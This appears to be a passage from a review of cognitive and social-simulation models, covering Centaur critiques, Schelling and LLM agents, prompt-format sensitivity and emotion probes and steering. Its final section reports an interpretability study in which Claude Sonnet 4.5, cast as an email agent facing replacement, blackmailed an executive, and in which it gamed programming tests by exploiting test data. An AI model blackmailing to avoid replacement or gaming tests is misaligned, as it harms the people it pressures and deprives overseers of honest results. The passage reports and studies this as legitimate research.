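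Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But in all four tasks, Centaur predicted significantly better with the true instructions than under any of the three changes, and Liu and Ding accept that it remains sensitive to context.

The first two changes are also weaker tests than they seem. In a task about planting trees, the record without instructions still described each tree's leaves and branches, the garden, the person's decision and the points that planting the tree would have earned. A human reader could work out the task from that. The person whose record was used never received the false instructions and did not always press J, so a model meant to predict this person should ignore those instructions. The prompt with no context is more troubling. A list of key presses contains nothing about trees, yet in two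 tasks Centaur still beat models that had information about the task.

The false instructions matter for controllability. The designer of a language-model John can add a sentence asking him to stay polite, but this works only if the model gives that sentence more weight than John's recorded behaviour, and Centaur's training favours the recorded behaviour.

Binz and colleagues had published a related result. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, they had Centaur predict each response without seeing the person's other choices. Its predictions were then only as good as those of the cognitive models. They attribute its usual advantage in these experiments to patterns across a person's choices. Such patterns are a real part of human behaviour, so it is legitimate for a model to use them, but they may have little to do with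 how people weigh up a gamble.

More recent tests suggest that the shortcut is at most part of the explanation. Oh and Gobet kept the layout of the prompts but replaced the details of what people saw, and of the feedback they received, with generic placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what their models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so choice history alone cannot explain how well such models predict. Part of the loss may have come from the altered prompts being unlike anything in the training data, and Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models instead of the original Centaur. Liu and Ding had selected the four tasks with the largest advantage over cognitive models, and earlier choices may be unusually informative in those tasks.

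*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested the original Centaur on nine studies in which people read code and answered questions about it. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's were. Centaur also depended less on earlier responses and benefited more from information about the task, the opposite of what would be expected if it relied purely on a shortcut.

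### Prediction without a mechanism

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this explains anything. In the abstract of *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady's *Science* article on the dispute, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), reports that Bowers's team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and that a prompt could make it respond in one millisecond.

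The digits are informative because Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, and Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants in it better than the cognitive model did. Centaur had evidently learned how people perform within the range of that experiment without acquiring anything like a limited memory. A theory-driven agent that can hold only seven items would fail at the eighth in any experiment, including those its author had not thought of.

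Binz and colleagues offer some evidence that Centaur resembles people internally. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people doing versions of the spaceship task with different stories better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that this may simply be because Centaur predicts behaviour better, since the brain and the model both have to represent the task. Binz and colleagues also had to fit a separate statistical model for each person and brain region to link Centaur's activity to the scans.

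Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like performance. They gave other language models background information about the spaceship task without training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some also closely matched brain activity.

Centaur's opacity also makes its mistakes less useful. EMA's anger at the bird's injury differed from the actor's apparent concern, and Marsella and Gratch could trace the difference to a missing rule. Orr and colleagues apply the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong" to Centaur because nobody could say whether a wrong prediction refuted the training data, the training method, the network's design or one of its 70 billion weights.

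Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, was more impressed. He told The New York Times that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject". The open-loop tests make his claim hard to accept without qualification.

Centaur's makers have made more modest claims than those in their press release. Orr and colleagues note that an early version of the paper presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version is more cautious. It describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) write that highly predictive models "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms". They address this problem by using Centaur to improve theories that people can read.

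### How Centaur improved a readable rule

Binz and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment in which people chose the better of two fictitious products. Four experts had each approved (1) or not approved (0) each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was. When the first expert approved only one of the two products, it was the better one 90% of the time. The figures for the other three experts were 80%, 70% and 60%.

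The original study considered three strategies: adding up the approvals weighted by reliability, counting them equally, or following the most reliable expert who rated the products differently (take-the-best). Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in text before answering, and asked it to explain what participants were doing. One of its suggestions combined two of the strategies, with participants choosing the product with more approvals and following the most reliable expert if the products were tied.

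The researchers wrote this rule as a formula and compared it with the others using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC is twice the total negative log-likelihood plus two for each adjustable parameter, so a lower value means a better fit after a penalty for flexibility. The new rule scored 181.7, better than any of the three original strategies. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices must have contained regularities that the rule missed.

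To find them, the team used scientific regret minimisation, a method that Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020. A readable model's errors usually combine unpredictable randomness with real patterns that the model lacks. If an opaque model predicts a choice well and the readable model does not, the choice probably reflects one of those patterns. Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices with the largest gap between Centaur and the rule. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals, apparently because a more reliable expert had approved it.

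In one of these cases, product A had the ratings 1001 and product B had 0111. The person chose A. The strategies score the two products as follows.

| Strategy | Weights for the four experts | A (1001) | B (0111) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by reliability | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | B |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 | A |

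Each model turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(score of A − score of B)))

The parameter β is positive and describes how consistently the person follows the strategy. DeepSeek-R1's rule first counts approvals. B leads by three to two, so there is no tie and the rule does not use the most reliable expert. The difference is −1, which gives P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^β). This is 27% if β is 1 and 5% if β is 3. P(A) stays below 50% for every positive β, so adjusting β cannot make the rule favour A.

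The researchers replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average. A new parameter σ, between 0 and 1, sets the share of take-the-best, and equal weighting has the rest. For this pair the difference becomes

σ × 0.25 + (1 − σ) × (−1) = 1.25σ − 1

which is positive if σ is above 0.8. For a person with σ = 0.9 and β = 10, the revised rule gives A a probability of 78%. For a person with σ = 0.5, it still favours B. The revised rule can therefore account for the choice, but only in people who rely heavily on the best expert.

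A reader can also work out what the parameter means. With σ = 0.9, a person follows the best expert when the other product has one more approval, as here, but not when it has two more. If A were 1000 and B were 0111, the difference would be 0.9 × 0.125 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.0875, which slightly favours B.

The revised rule, which has two parameters per person, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. When the analysis included only the original three strategies, people seemed to weight approvals by reliability, but with the new rule added, the data suggest that they mix two simpler strategies. An auditor can calculate the rule's prediction for all 256 possible pairs of ratings, and a designer can raise σ to make a simulated shopper trust the top expert more.

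The AIC may make the revised rule look slightly better than it is. It penalises extra parameters but doesn't correct for choosing a formula after looking at the choices it has to explain. Binz and colleagues don't report a test on new participants. They also used their own judgement twice, to pick one of DeepSeek-R1's explanations and then to see the pattern in the ten choices.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues later automated the second step for the same experiment. A program finds the choices that Centaur predicts better than the current rule, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the rule's code to account for them. After five rounds, the rules had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best reached 71.7. Several gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, much as the researchers' version does. Centaur may not be necessary for this, since Oh and Gobet mention a system that wrote readable models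 without it that were equally predictive.

Researchers who use Centaur as the reference rely on it having captured nearly everything predictable in people's choices. Oh and Gobet trust such models as a reference only for the types of experiment in Psych-101. The product experiment was one of these, so Centaur had already learned from other people's choices between the same kinds of products.

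## Simulated societies, from simple rules to language-model agents

The readable rule that Centaur helped to improve describes one shopper at a time, but many questions in social science are about what happens when people react to one another, such as how a mixed neighbourhood becomes segregated. Researchers study these questions with agent-based models, simulations in which many agents follow stated rules and together produce a collective pattern. In some of these models a one-line rule sets each agent's behaviour, while in recent ones each agent is a language model with a memory and a plan for the day.

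### Schelling's neighbourhood

In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling published one of the best-known agent-based models. Households of two types occupy a grid with some empty cells. As *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026) summarises the rule, a household moves if the share of its neighbours of the other type exceeds its tolerance, and it goes to the nearest empty cell that would satisfy it.

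A small example uses a grid of two rows and six columns, with four households of type A, four of type B, and dots marking the empty cells. Neighbours are the households in adjoining cells, including diagonal ones, and every household has a tolerance of 50%. The order of moves and the choice between equally near cells are arbitrary.

| Step | Top row | Bottom row | Reason for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
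| Start | A B · A B · | B A · B A · | Two of every household's three neighbours are of the other type (67%) |
| 1 | · B A A B · | B A · B A · | The A in the top left corner moves to column 3, where the share is 50% |
| 2 | · B A A B · | B · A B A · | The A in column 2 of the bottom row moves to column 3, where the share is also 50% |
| 3 | · B A A B · | B B A · A · | The B in column 4 now has four A neighbours out of five, and moves to column 2 |
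| 4 | B B A A · · | B B A · A · | The B in column 5 has only A neighbours left, and moves to the top left corner |

After four moves everyone is satisfied, with all the Bs on the left and all the As on the right. Each household would have accepted a neighbourhood that was half A and half B, but on average only 23% of a household's neighbours are now of the other type. Some moves also caused others. The B that left in step 3 started with 67% A neighbours, and the two As that settled beside it raised this to 80%.

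To test whether the tolerance caused the separation, we can raise it to 70%, change nothing else, and rerun the model with pencil and paper. The starting share of 67% is now acceptable, so nobody moves and the grid stays mixed.

The test identifies a cause only within the model. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, point out that agent-based models can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. Critics of Schelling's model object that it makes segregation look like the natural result of mutual dislike, and ignores structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain districts. Anyone who reads the model's rule can immediately see that it leaves out bank lending.

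Larooij and Törnberg describe a replication crisis in rule-based modelling, in which other researchers could almost never reproduce published models and traced some findings to software bugs. Many social scientists also found the models too crude, because the agents seldom held beliefs, kept memories or told stories.

### Twenty-five agents in Smallville

Language models seemed to remedy that crudeness. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents in Smallville, a simulated town with a café, a college and a pharmacy. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent's job and relationships, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, generated the agents' behaviour.

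A prompt could not hold everything that had happened to an agent, so the program kept a memory stream, a dated list of observations in plain English. Before each decision it scored every memory and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking one's crush out on a date. Relevance measures how similar in meaning the memory is to the current situation, which the program calculates from vectors for the two texts. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds them.

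Suppose Isabella, who works at the café, is talking to a customer about a party, and her memory stream holds only three entries. The figures are illustrative.

| Memory | Hours ago | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |
| Maria and Isabella planned the party | 24 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.64 + 0.67 + 1 = 2.30 |
| Maria confessed to a crush | 72 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.50 |

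If there is room for only one memory, the program chooses the planning of the party.

Retrieval alone produced shallow answers. When a user asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he named the neighbour he passed most often, though they had never had a real conversation. The researchers therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, the model reads the latest 100 records, proposes three questions about them and writes general conclusions, citing the records that support each one. With reflection, Klaus concluded that he and Maria both cared about research, and he chose her instead.

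Planning solved the separate problem of agents duplicating actions. When asked repeatedly what Klaus would do next, the model had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. In the final design, the model first drafts the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, it also checks whether something the agent has just observed is a reason to depart from the plan.

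The best-known result is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold it and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Isabella invited others, Maria helped decorate and asked Klaus to come, and five agents turned up.

An auditor can read much of this process. The memory stream records what each agent observed, which conclusions the program stored, and which records each conclusion was based on. It doesn't show why the model rated a memory 8 rather than 4, or why Klaus accepted the invitation.

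To evaluate the agents, the researchers interviewed them about their memories, plans and reactions, and human raters ranked the answers by believability. The full design ranked first. Agents without reflection ranked lower, agents without reflection or planning ranked lower still, and agents that also lacked memory came last. The full design also ranked above crowdworkers who answered as the same characters, so the ratings can hardly measure how closely the agents resemble people.

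### A thousand real people

Later, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated people with the individuals they represented. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, completed a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then put each person's information into a prompt and asked a language model to answer held-back questions as that person. The study first appeared in November 2024, and its current version has a new title and uses Claude Opus 5.5.

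| Basis for predicting the survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People do not always repeat their own answers, so 79.5% is a fairer target than 100%. The project is often cited for an accuracy of 85%, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this earlier figure is a share of people's own consistency. On the same scale, the simulation now reaches 87% using the interview and 92% using the interview plus survey answers. These figures make the simulation look better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%. Measured from that 75%, the interview closes half of the gap to people's own consistency, and the combination closes two thirds. This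 is still a real gain over demographic details, which were barely better than no information about the person.

The gain did not extend to behaviour in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for predictions from demographic details, 0.29 for predictions from the combined information, and 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

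The simulated people also varied too little and reacted too strongly. The spread of their survey answers was 70% of the real spread with demographic details alone and 87% with the combined information. In the experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the real one with demographic details and 4.9 times with the combined information. A researcher who planned a study around a simulated effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

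The simulated people also did not interact with each other. The study measures how well a model answers for one person in isolation, but a simulated society also needs agents that react realistically to one another.

### What believable agents leave open

Larooij and Törnberg excluded the thousand-person study from their review because its agents do not interact. Their March 2025 search yielded 35 studies of interacting language-model agents that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which they consider progress over older agent-based models. But 22 studies relied mainly on subjective judgements, including 15 that relied on them entirely. Some studies asked a language model whether the simulation was plausible. Most reported a single run, although the same prompt can produce a different result each time. One person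 classified all the studies, so a few may be in the wrong category, but this is unlikely to change the overall pattern.

Even good ratings would not show that a simulation explains anything, partly because researchers often check the wrong thing. In a simulation meant to explain how a feed algorithm affects a social network, the posts may read exactly like human posts while the agents share and follow for quite different reasons than people do. Larooij and Törnberg want researchers to test the behaviour that the explanation depends on, such as how exposure to a post changes what people share.

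Another reason is that language models are trained on social-science literature, so a simulated echo chamber may reproduce published descriptions of echo chambers instead of arising from the agents' interactions. This cannot happen in Schelling's model, where each household has only a type and a tolerance.

Comparisons with human data sometimes reveal differences that a rater would miss. On Reddit, early likes and dislikes influence later reactions. One reviewed study reproduced this herd effect, but it was stronger among the agents than among people.

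### When a list replaces a paragraph

A simulation's result could depend on an arbitrary detail of the prompt even if it matches human data. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that agent receives 5 points and the other receives none.

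The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns it could exploit and stay competitive. They formatted these instructions as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Switching from the paragraph to the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2.

In October, the same team published a fuller analysis with slightly different figures, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Each condition had 30 runs. The table gives changes in cooperation in percentage points.

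| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description: paragraph to list | −75.2 | −1.3 | −77.7 | −35.7 |
| Description: paragraph to table | −1.2 | −7.7 | −14.3 | −36.0 |
| Game instructions: largest difference between three wordings | 19.3 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Game history: largest difference between four layouts | 6.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 13.8 |

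GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph and 23% with the list. The wording differs slightly, because the list uses short commands and the paragraph uses full sentences. But the table contains almost the same commands as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated nearly as often with the table as with the paragraph, so the layout must account for most of the difference in that model. In Gemini, the list and the table had the same effect, so the wording may be responsible.

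Some sensitivity to the instructions would be realistic. One version of the game described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, and people might well respond to that wording too. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that mean something in the situation under study from those that concern only the implementation. A result that depends on the first kind applies under certain social conditions, but one that depends on bullet points is an artefact. DeepSeek's stability isn't necessarily a virtue, since an agent that cooperates almost every time would also be stable.

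Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem reliably, and would have drawn attention to the wrong format. Changing the format from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two such agents played each other, but by only 27 points on average against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting. Changing it from paragraph to table moved cooperation by 1 point between two agents and by 59 points against the fixed strategies.

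This undermines control, because a designer may change more than intended. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ambition reduces cooperation. She adds three ambitious traits to an agent's description and, because it is now long, turns it into a list. If cooperation drops by 70 points, she cannot tell whether the ambition or the list caused it. By contrast, she could change the tolerance in Schelling's model from 50% to 70% without changing anything else. Some researchers hope to regain this precision by adjusting a trait inside the network instead of describing it in words.

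Replication is also harder. A team may get the opposite result if it knows an agent's traits but not the exact prompt, or if it uses a different model. The two papers by Ye and colleagues contain an example. Both simulate 100 GPT-5.2 agents that post, reply and repost about AI regulation on a social network, and both measure how much the agents interact with others who share their opinion.

In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened this tendency, while the agents' probability of being active made no significant difference. In October, the probability of being active had a clear effect and the number of posts did not. The papers' different statistical tests cannot fully explain this change, because the estimated effect of the number of posts also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

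The obvious remedy is to repeat each simulation with other formats, settings and models, and to draw only the conclusions that hold across all of them. Ye and colleagues provide a checklist for this and accept that no single study can test everything. Cost is one obstacle. In an example from Larooij and Törnberg, a simulation with 100 agents, 100 steps and ten interactions per agent at each step requires 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with a cheap model and $100 with a better one. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. Larooij and Törnberg give the second figure as half a million dollars, which does not follow from their own numbers.

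### The case for agents that talk

Defenders of language-model agents can reply that simple rules avoid these problems by leaving out most of social life. In Smallville, Sam tells Tom that he is running for mayor. Tom later tells Isabella that he dislikes Sam and considers him out of touch, and others discuss Sam's chances. A rule-based model of the same rumour might give each agent a number for its opinion of Sam and a probability of passing the news on. The modeller would have to decide in advance how much a remark like Tom's lowers the number. A remark can also be ambiguous, or persuade one listener and annoy another, and a language model can respond to such differences without anyone listing them first.

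This ability is most useful for exploration. A researcher planning a new moderation policy for a forum could try it on simulated users, look for unexpected reactions, and then test the interesting ones on people. Testing a mistaken idea wastes one experiment, which does less harm than a mistaken explanation that ends up in a policy. Ye and colleagues therefore ask for only modest checks when a simulation is used to generate hypotheses, and for much stricter ones when it supports a causal explanation or a policy. Larooij and Törnberg also suggest that these simulations may be most productive as creative tools in the early stages of theorising.

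In the thousand-person study, the simulated effects were far too large, but they correlated strongly with the real ones across the five experiments (r = 0.92 with the combined information). A simulation might therefore help researchers pick the most promising of several experiments even if it cannot predict their results. However, five experiments are very few to support this conclusion, and the agents in them did not interact.

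The earlier objections also apply to exploration. If a simulated forum turns hostile because the descriptions were formatted as a list, the researcher has learned only about the model. Running the simulation in two or three formats would catch the worst cases with little extra effort.

### Keeping the language model outside

Tang and Törnberg propose using a language model to help build a simulation, but not within the simulation itself. The researcher describes the question, the types of agent and their environment. The model then suggests which variables matter and writes explicit rules, which the researcher can revise or reject. The model also turns the accepted rules into code and recommends robustness tests. The system logs every prompt, comment and output so others can reconstruct how the rules were developed. This approach resembles the assisted version of FAtiMA, in which learned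 components draft an agent that then runs on readable rules.

Their first test was Schelling's own problem. The prompt described two groups on a grid who prefer neighbours like themselves, without giving a rule. The language model produced this one:

signal = α × (share of neighbours of the same type) + (1 − α) × (share of empty cells nearby)

A household moves if the signal is lower than its preference for a uniform neighbourhood. On a grid of 400 cells with 300 agents, the simulation produced clusters like Schelling's, although households moved to random empty cells rather than to the nearest suitable one.

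Tang and Törnberg write that the logic closely mirrors the original and that the extra term for empty cells makes a hidden assumption visible. But the term also changes who moves. With α = 0.5, a household whose neighbours are all of its own type, with no empty cells nearby, has a signal of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If its preference is 0.6, it will move, although no household in Schelling's model would leave a completely uniform neighbourhood. This may partly explain why segregation was highest at preferences between 0.5 and 0.6 and very low above 0.7. Tang and Törnberg attribute that pattern entirely to the constant moving of households that are hard to satisfy, as in Schelling-type models.

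The possible flaw came from a language model that nobody can inspect, but it is visible in one line of arithmetic. If the same model had played the households directly, a similar quirk could have influenced every move without being visible anywhere. Explicit rules also take little compute to run, so the researchers could repeat the simulation 50 times and vary the preference in steps of 0.1.

Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that the language model had probably been trained on descriptions of Schelling's model, because it is so famous. They therefore added a less standard case, based on the theory that people stay silent when they believe they are in the minority. In this simulation, 80% of the agents represent people and 20% represent AI accounts that always speak. Opinions are split 60 to 40. Under the generated rule, an agent that represents a person estimates support for its opinion from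 its neighbours and the media. If the estimate is too low given the agent's fear of isolation, the agent loses confidence, and it stops speaking when its confidence falls below a certain level.

About 80% of the minority ended up silent, while few in the majority did. When the simulated media gave the minority opinion extra visibility, this gap shrank, and with enough extra visibility it disappeared. One drawback was that more of the majority fell silent.

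This second case only partly addresses the worry about memorised knowledge, because the theory dates from the 1970s and other researchers had already simulated it. Tang and Törnberg also did not compare either simulation with data about people. Their code is in a private repository until the project ends, so for now outsiders can read the rules but have to ask for the program. The rules are simple partly because they leave out what makes language-model agents attractive. Each agent has a fixed opinion of 0 or 1, which it can express or keep to itself, so agents cannot change one another's opinions.

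## Reading and steering emotion inside a language model

Tang and Törnberg deal with the opacity of language models by keeping them out of the running simulation. Other researchers keep the model in the simulation and try to read the numbers that pass between its layers. If they could find John's anger there as reliably as in a hand-built agent's entries, a designer could look it up and change it, and the usual objection to learned agents would be much weaker.

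### Directions in a list of numbers

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a token at a given layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 2,048 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of entries whose combined value grows when a concept is present.

A probe is a small classifier that finds such a direction. To build one for anger, a researcher collects texts about angry and calm customers, records the activation for each and fits one weight per entry. The probe then multiplies each entry of a new activation x by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

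score = w · x + b

Suppose activations have only two entries and the waiter's answer produces x = (1, 0.5). If the anger probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a probability of 50%.

Steering uses the same direction to change the activation. The program adds a multiple of w while the network is running, and the remaining layers continue from the new values. Adding 2w gives

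(1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.1)

The probe's score is now 2, so the probability of anger has risen to 88%. Subtracting 2w would have lowered it to 12%.

The first entry may also represent another trait, such as how formally John speaks. Steering has raised it from 1 to 2.2, although the designer wanted to change only his anger. A designer who knows the direction for formality, (1, 0), can remove its overlap with the anger direction and steer along (0, 1) instead. The activation then becomes (1, 2.5), which keeps formality unchanged and still raises the probability of anger to 83%. However, this method prevents unwanted changes only to concepts whose directions are known.

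Probes also find only the concepts researchers think to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need concepts chosen in advance. It is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the activation from that list. Each entry is a feature, which researchers name by examining the texts in which its value is high. To steer the model, researchers raise or lower a feature before the autoencoder rebuilds the activation.

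The list has to be longer because networks store more concepts than they have entries, so the directions overlap. If our two-entry network uses (1, 0) for formality, (0, 1) for hunger and (0.6, 0.8) for anger, the activation (1.2, 1.6) could mean either 1.2 units of formality and 1.6 of hunger, or two units of anger. A sparse autoencoder tends to give the second reading because it uses fewer features. This is often a sensible guess, but we can't confirm it from the activation alone.

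### Appraisals that nobody wrote

Yongsatianchot and colleagues had speculated that GPT-4 might have learned something like appraisal variables. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) searched for such variables inside ten open models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Jonathan Gratch, who co-developed EMA, was a co-author.

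They used about 6,800 short descriptions of real events. Each writer had chosen the emotion they felt from a list of 13 and rated the event on appraisals such as pleasantness and other people's responsibility. One writer felt pride after baking a delicious strawberry cobbler, and gave the highest rating for pleasantness and the lowest for other people's responsibility. Another felt fear when a housemate attacked with a knife, and gave the opposite ratings.

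The models named each writer's emotion correctly at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. Tak and colleagues then analysed only the events that each model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. Their findings therefore describe how the models reach correct answers and may not apply to incorrect ones.

The researchers trained a separate emotion probe for every layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose until layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off, and in the other models it also levelled off from about the middle. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, did much better on the early layers, so those layers already contained some information that the simple probe could not detect.

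A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Tak and colleagues copied activations recorded while the model processed one event into its processing of another. In the middle layers, this often transferred the first event's emotion to the second. When they changed the task to repeating the first word of the text, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers seem to have a particular role in labelling emotions.

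They next trained probes on the writers' appraisal ratings to get a direction for each appraisal. They removed each direction's overlap with the other appraisals, as in the formality example, and then steered Llama 3.2 1B along the resulting directions at layer 9.

| Change to the appraisals | Effect on the emotions the model named |
|---|---|
| Others more responsible | More anger |
| Others less responsible | More guilt |
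| More pleasant | More joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| More pleasant, others less responsible | More pride, no joy |
| Less pleasant, others less responsible | More guilt and fear, no anger |

This is close to what appraisal theory predicts, although nobody had given the model any rules linking appraisals to emotions. But in early layers, making events more pleasant could reduce joy and pride, and in late layers steering did very little. Tak and colleagues attribute the weak effect in late layers to the directions for appraisals and emotions, which are related in earlier layers but almost independent by the last one.

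The resemblance to EMA is also limited. EMA calculates the appraisals first and derives the emotion from them. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals inside the language model may only be correlated with the emotions, or may even result from them. They ran the appraisal experiments only on their smallest model, which chose one word from a fixed list. The task was to infer a writer's emotion, so the results do not show whether anything similar affects how an agent behaves.

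### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) addressed that question in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion.

To find the direction for "desperate", the researchers ran the stories through the model again and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. They then subtracted the average activation across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral texts, since these might reflect style or subject matter.

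Because the model had supplied its own examples, and the researchers had read only ten stories for each of 30 emotions, they needed to check the directions on other material. In a large collection of documents, the directions were strongest in passages about the right emotion. More convincingly, they also responded to changes in meaning when the wording hardly changed. In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. The direction for fear became stronger as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous.

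For the main experiments, they steered the model while it played an AI agent in two scenarios. In the first, the agent works with a company's email and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In the second, the agent gets a programming task whose tests require a speed that no honest solution can reach, so it can pass only by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The steering in this table added or subtracted 5% of the usual size of an activation.

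| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with the programming shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Less desperation | 0% | 0% |
| More calm | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the model took shortcuts about 5% of the time with strong steering against desperation and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

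These effects are large and do not seem to result from disturbing the network in just any direction, since steering towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail rarer. But the effects did not always increase with stronger steering. Adding a little anger increased blackmail. Adding a lot reduced it, because the agent told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, and an auditor who counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement. Strong steering against calm often had the same result.

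Steering that improves one behaviour can worsen another. Steering towards calm made blackmail and shortcuts rarer, but it also made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately. Steering against calm made its answers harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. When steered strongly towards "loving", it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. When steered strongly against calm, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. The designer of a counselling agent could not accept either steered answer, and would have to test every adjustment on many kinds of user.

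Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for something like EMA's mood, a lasting record of how a character feels even when the conversation is about something else. Their emotion directions mostly concern the current or next few words and apply to whoever is speaking, so the researchers trained another probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about other things. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, against 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. High accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data therefore does not show that a probe detects emotion.

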